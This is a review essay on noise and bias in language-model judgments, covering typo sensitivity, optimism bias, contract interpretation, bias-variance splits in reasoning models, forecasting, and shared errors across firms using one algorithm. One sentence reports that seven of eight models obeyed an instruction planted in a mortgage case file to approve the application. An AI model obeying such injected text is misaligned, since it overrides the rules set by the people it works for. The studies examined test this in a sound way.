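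Kahneman's argument therefore depends on how an algorithm is made consistent. A model of a human judge is fitted to many of that person's judgments, so much of their noise cancels out. Fixing an AI system's random seed only makes it repeat one judgment, with that judgment's noise still in it.

Small changes in wording can also change an answer, even at a temperature of zero. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four language models that researchers might use to check texts for social bias. Each model read 3,822 passages, each about two named people, and answered a question such as which of two employees lacked stamina. The model had to decide whether the passage pointed to the first person, the second or neither. Ryu and colleagues then gave each word of three or more letters a 30 percent chance of containing a typo and asked again.

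| Model | Released | Verdicts changed | From neither to one person | From one person to neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | June 2026 | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |

Newer models changed their verdicts less often, but four models from four companies are too few to separate the effect of age from the effects of size and training. The three open models ran without random sampling, so the typos must have caused their changes. Some of GPT-5.4's changes could be ordinary sampling noise, which would fit their nearly even split between the two directions.

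Random typos biased the oldest model, raising the share of passages it classified as pointing to one person from 45 to 51 percent. Averaging its answers over many misspelt copies of each passage would not remove the difference. In Costello and Watts's model of memory, random errors also shift the average answer.

Language models can be very steady when they have a clear rule to apply. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models decisions with explicit rules in health care, finance and education. In one case, a mortgage applicant had a credit score of 672, below the minimum of 680. The researchers added either a moving story of hardship or a neutral passage of similar length, on a subject such as a botanical garden.

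The stories had almost no effect, equivalent to raising approvals from 50 to about 50.15 percent. In earlier experiments on people, the effect of emotional or otherwise slanted descriptions was equivalent to a rise from 50 percent to between 65 and 86 percent. The comparison is rough because the people faced different tasks.

Kahneman hoped for this kind of steadiness, since striking but irrelevant details are a common source of noise in human decisions. But a one-line formula could apply the credit threshold just as steadily. The models' steadiness also had limits, since seven of the eight obeyed a planted instruction in the case file to approve the application regardless.

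Switching models can shift every answer at once. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 language models for the probability that a plan would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100. Averaged over 60 scenarios, their total was 4 to 17 points too high for 14 of the models. It was 5 points too low for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 points too low for its Claude Sonnet 4.6.

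Cho and Koshiyama's score adds a model's probabilities for success and failure and subtracts 100. They call a positive score optimism, but swapping the two probabilities wouldn't change it. A very optimistic model that gave success 95 percent and failure 5 percent would score zero. The score therefore shows whether a model gives too high a probability to whichever outcome the question mentions.

This tendency is a bias, not sampling noise. It hardly changed with the temperature in the two models that Cho and Koshiyama retested. But they found that the additional training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant raised the totals by 15 to 41 points in four Llama models and lowered them by 6 to 16 points in five Qwen models. A firm that updates its language model could therefore see all its forecasts shift in the same direction even though no facts have changed.

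### Agreement on right and wrong answers

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested people and language models on legal interpretation. They hid one clause in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose the result from four options. Lay readers were right 55 percent of the time, and lawyers and judges 59 percent. Six language models, run 20 times each, were right 88 percent of the time.

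Arbel and Hoffman report that different models "kept returning the same answer". They don't give a rate of agreement, but the accuracy figures set limits on it. If 88 percent of runs pick the right answer, two runs chosen at random must agree at least 78 percent of the time. Two lay readers could have agreed no more than about 56 percent of the time, even if everyone who was wrong about a contract picked the same wrong option. The models were therefore less noisy than the lay readers, and on these questions they were also more accurate.

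On one question, however, the models agreed on a wrong answer. A tea company had forecast that it would need extra bottles, then refused to take them after a manufacturer made them. In 84 runs, the models correctly concluded that the manufacturer could demand payment. The follow-up question was what price it could demand. The hidden clause allowed either the current market price or the cost of materials plus storage. Human readers did much better on this question than the models, which got it wrong in all 84 runs. In 81 of those runs, the models gave the price listed elsewhere in the contract.

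The models' agreement seems to come partly from shared expectations about what contracts usually contain. When Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only the title of the contract, the models were right 68 percent of the time. With the full contract, they were almost always right if the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60 percent of the time if it was unusual. That was still better than any group of people.

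### Bias and variance over repeated runs

Running a model again can expose random mistakes but not consistent ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much each kind contributes to the errors of language models. They ran each model many times on the same question and separated bias, the gap between its average answer and the right one, from variance, the scatter around that average. Over a set of questions, they calculated

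variance share = total variance / (total bias² + total variance)

They call this share "error-incoherence".

Suppose two models each get 90 percent of yes-or-no questions right. The first always misses the same 10 questions out of 100, so its variance share is zero. The second misses each question in one run out of ten. Its squared bias on each question is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so its variance share is 90 percent. Taking the majority answer from three runs would reduce the second model's error rate from 10 to 2.8 percent but leave the first model's at 10 percent.

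Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tests included science and general knowledge exams, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In most tests, each model answered every question at least 30 times. In the exams, the worked examples in the prompt also changed from run to run, so some of the variance there comes from the prompt's wording.

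For every model, the variance share rose as the reasoning got longer. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer runs on the same question. The longer runs had a clearly higher variance share, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

Critics object that this comparison still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the scatter. A question might have only one answer that a short argument can support but several that a long one can. On such a question, longer runs would differ more from one another because of the question itself, whichever model was answering.

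Another criticism is that the variance share measures what proportion of a model's error is random, not how often the model is wrong. A model that makes one random mistake in a thousand runs has a share of almost 100 percent, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has a share of zero. A very accurate model can therefore have a high share, and "incoherence" in this sense doesn't mean a system reasons badly or has no stable goals.

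Hägele and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors, but their errors were not reliably more consistent. Among Qwen3 models, the share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose slightly on the hardest ones.

On hard problems, then, a language model that reasons at length is more like a human judge than a formula. But its noise is easier to remove than a person's, because each run starts with no memory of earlier ones. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, but the bias did not change.

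Averaging is less useful when a model takes actions as well as answering questions. A firm can average 32 estimates for a repair job, but once the model has emailed the customer, generating more versions of the email won't change what was sent.

### What "variance" means in studies of AI forecasters

Forecasting studies use similar words for different quantities. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the bias-information-noise model to the language model GPT-OSS-120B. They trained five versions of it on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether US inflation would reach 4 percent. Each version used a different formula to reward probabilities that were close to the outcome. In theory, a forecaster does best under all five formulas by reporting its true probability, but the formulas penalise mistakes differently.

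On 965 new questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186. The trained versions scored between 0.165 and 0.173. Always predicting 28.5 percent, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.204.

Versions with nearly the same accuracy had improved in different ways. The one trained on the Brier score gained more information than any other version but hardly reduced its noise. One trained on a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, improved much more through noise reduction. Two other versions became noisier, but reductions in bias and gains in information more than made up for it. The difference between the Brier and logarithmic versions held up when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training. In the human forecasting tournament, noise reduction was the largest part of every improvement. A model that learns from thousands of outcomes evidently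 doesn't have to improve the way people do.

A July 2026 study, *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, seems to give much stronger support to the view that most error is noise. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues asked four language models to predict prices up to a week ahead in 111 betting markets about Ukraine, many of them on whether Russia would capture a particular town. Variance made up 91 to 98 percent of the models' mean squared error, and squared bias made up the rest.

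Khandoga and colleagues don't define variance, but it appears to mean the scatter of a model's errors across different markets, not across repeated runs. Suppose a model is always 10 points too high on half of the markets and 6 points too low on the other half. Its average error is 2 points, so its squared bias is 4. Its mean squared error is 68, and the remaining 64, or 94 percent, is variance, even though the model would make exactly the same errors if it were run again. The 91 to 98 percent therefore doesn't measure noise in Kahneman's sense. It also includes price changes that nobody could have predicted.

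| Study | What counts as variance or noise | Would it be zero for a perfectly repeatable model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hägele and colleagues | Scatter in one model's answers to the same question | Yes |
| Turtel and colleagues | Variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes | No |
| Khandoga and colleagues | Apparently, scatter in a model's errors across different questions | No |

Only the first definition shows how much error repeated sampling could remove. Turtel and colleagues sampled five forecasts per question, but their noise term also includes mistakes the model would make every time, such as consistent overconfidence.

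### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

Khandoga and colleagues cite work showing that by 2025, AI systems that research a question in several steps before answering had matched superforecasters. Language models without this multi-step research had already surpassed crowds of non-experts.

Tests of older models gave much less favourable results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, while the website's combined human forecast did better, at 0.084. However, the models saw only the title and background of each question, and two of the models date from 2024. The scores are therefore useful as a baseline for later progress, but they don't measure how well current systems forecast.

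AI and superforecasters could be equally accurate and still make different kinds of errors. Turtel and colleagues leave it to future research to compare bias, information and noise in models and people.

### When many firms use one algorithm

The main objection to replacing people with a consistent algorithm is that everyone who relies on it makes the same mistakes, when their own mistakes would have varied. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgment.

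For example, two firms might each want to hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is excellent. Each firm's recruiter has a 50 percent chance of ranking the excellent applicant first, and an algorithm has a 60 percent chance. Otherwise the excellent applicant is equally likely to come second or third. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant who is left.

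| Method | Chance that firm A hires the excellent applicant | Chance that firm B does | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 40.6% | 40.6% | 81.3% |
| A uses the algorithm, B its recruiter | 47.5% | 37.5% | 85.0% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

Each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet when both adopt it, they end up slightly worse off than when they relied on recruiters, because a second recruiter may notice the excellent applicant if the first overlooks them, while a second copy of the algorithm will repeat the first one's mistake. With a much more accurate algorithm, the firms would gain despite the shared errors, but in this example it would have to rank the excellent applicant first more than 62.5 percent of the time.

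Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrary rejection is a special moral concern when the same algorithm shuts a person out of a wide range of opportunities, but not when it comes from one employer.

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five reject only about one qualified applicant in 3,000. If they all use the same algorithm, with the same error rate, all five reject one in five. The number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but with the shared algorithm they all fall on the same people. Even if the algorithm halved the error rate, one qualified applicant in ten would still be rejected by all five.

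Human recruiters' mistakes are not fully independent either. If most recruiters distrust an unusual career path, someone with such a career may be rejected everywhere even if no employer uses an algorithm. A fair comparison would therefore measure how often mistakes coincide among people as well as among algorithms.

Equally accurate models that disagree could reduce the problem. If the five employers used different models, an applicant whom one model misjudged might do well with another. This would deliberately reintroduce pattern noise, but applicants would benefit from having a partly independent chance with each employer.

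### Mistakes that models share with each other and with people

Using models from different companies helps only if the models make different mistakes. Spiro found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of .77, and concluded that the three are in effect "a single oracle with noise". Spiro contrasted this with correlations of .1 to .3 between human forecasters in earlier research.

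The correlation exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so two models' errors on the same question both include the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a set of events, half of which happen, and each gives random probabilities that average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of .96, because both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Spiro's comparison with people would be more informative if it used people's errors on the same questions.

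The published figures also imply that averaging the three models' forecasts would have given a Brier score of about 0.150, better than the best single model's 0.161. The gain would have been far larger if the models' errors had been independent, but some of the remaining error comes from events that were hard to foresee.

The direction of the mistakes is better evidence of shared error. All three models overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This fits Cho and Koshiyama's finding that most models overestimate the probability of whatever outcome the question mentions. Averaging the three models' forecasts would leave a bias of about 11 points.

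Spiro also compared the models' errors with those in human forecasts made on Metaculus before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The models' and people's overestimates varied by subject in a similar way, with a correlation of .87. Both overestimated most on technology questions, by about 25 points. Spiro's explanation is that the models learned people's errors from their training data.

This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The correlation is based on five subject areas, one of which had only 16 questions from the earlier period. The people and the models also forecast many of the same events, so if few of the technology events happened to occur, both would appear to have overestimated their likelihood. After ChatGPT's launch the correlation fell to −.28, which could be chance. Spiro found no clear sign that language models had influenced the human forecasts on the site, but the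 test was too weak to rule out a modest effect.

Khandoga and colleagues found stronger evidence of a shared source of error. They gave models the same forecasting questions with and without English-language news. When the news moved a forecast towards Russian capture of a town, the change was in the wrong direction 64 to 72 percent of the time. This happened with all four models, including one whose training data extended past the events. The wording of the news seems to have misled the models in the same way, and human readers of the same reports might make the same mistake.

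If models and people share an error, a person who checks the AI's answer may not notice it.

### Finding and correcting a consistent error

Defenders of algorithms, including Kahneman, reply that a consistent error is easier to find and correct than a scattered one. When outcomes are hard to predict, an algorithm's lack of noise makes its bias only slightly easier to find. Suppose weather and late deliveries add a scatter of 20 days to every job, and the building firm wants to measure a bias to within about 5 days. It would need records of about 87 jobs for its estimators and 64 for the noise-free algorithm.

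A more important advantage is that researchers can experiment on an algorithm by changing one fact in a case and running it again as often as they like. Ryu and colleagues did this with typos, and Chun and Elkins with hardship stories. A judge who read the same file with and without a hardship story would probably recognise the file. A firm that finds an error in an algorithm can also correct it for all future decisions at once, whereas retraining recruiters takes time and may not work.

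Some errors are easier to correct than others. If a model gives 65 percent for success and 45 percent for failure, a firm can treat the second answer as 55 percent for success and use the midpoint, 60 percent. This removes the contradiction, but not any error that is the same in both versions of the question. Warning a model about its bias works less well. Cho and Koshiyama estimated that telling GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic removed only about a third of its bias.

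In the Ukraine forecasts, adding reports from Ukrainian military sources reduced the bias towards Russian capture in all three models that Khandoga and colleagues tested this way. The bias almost disappeared in one model but remained large in another. The same reports made two of the models less accurate on diplomatic questions, so a correction that helps with one kind of question can reduce accuracy on another.

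Errors on particular cases are the hardest to find. When repeated runs of a model give different answers, the user can tell that the case is difficult, but there is no such sign when the runs share an error. In the dispute over the bottles, 81 of 84 runs gave the same wrong price, and a lawyer who ran the models again would only have become more confident in it. Arbel and Hoffman could recognise the mistake because they had the clause that was missing from the models' input.
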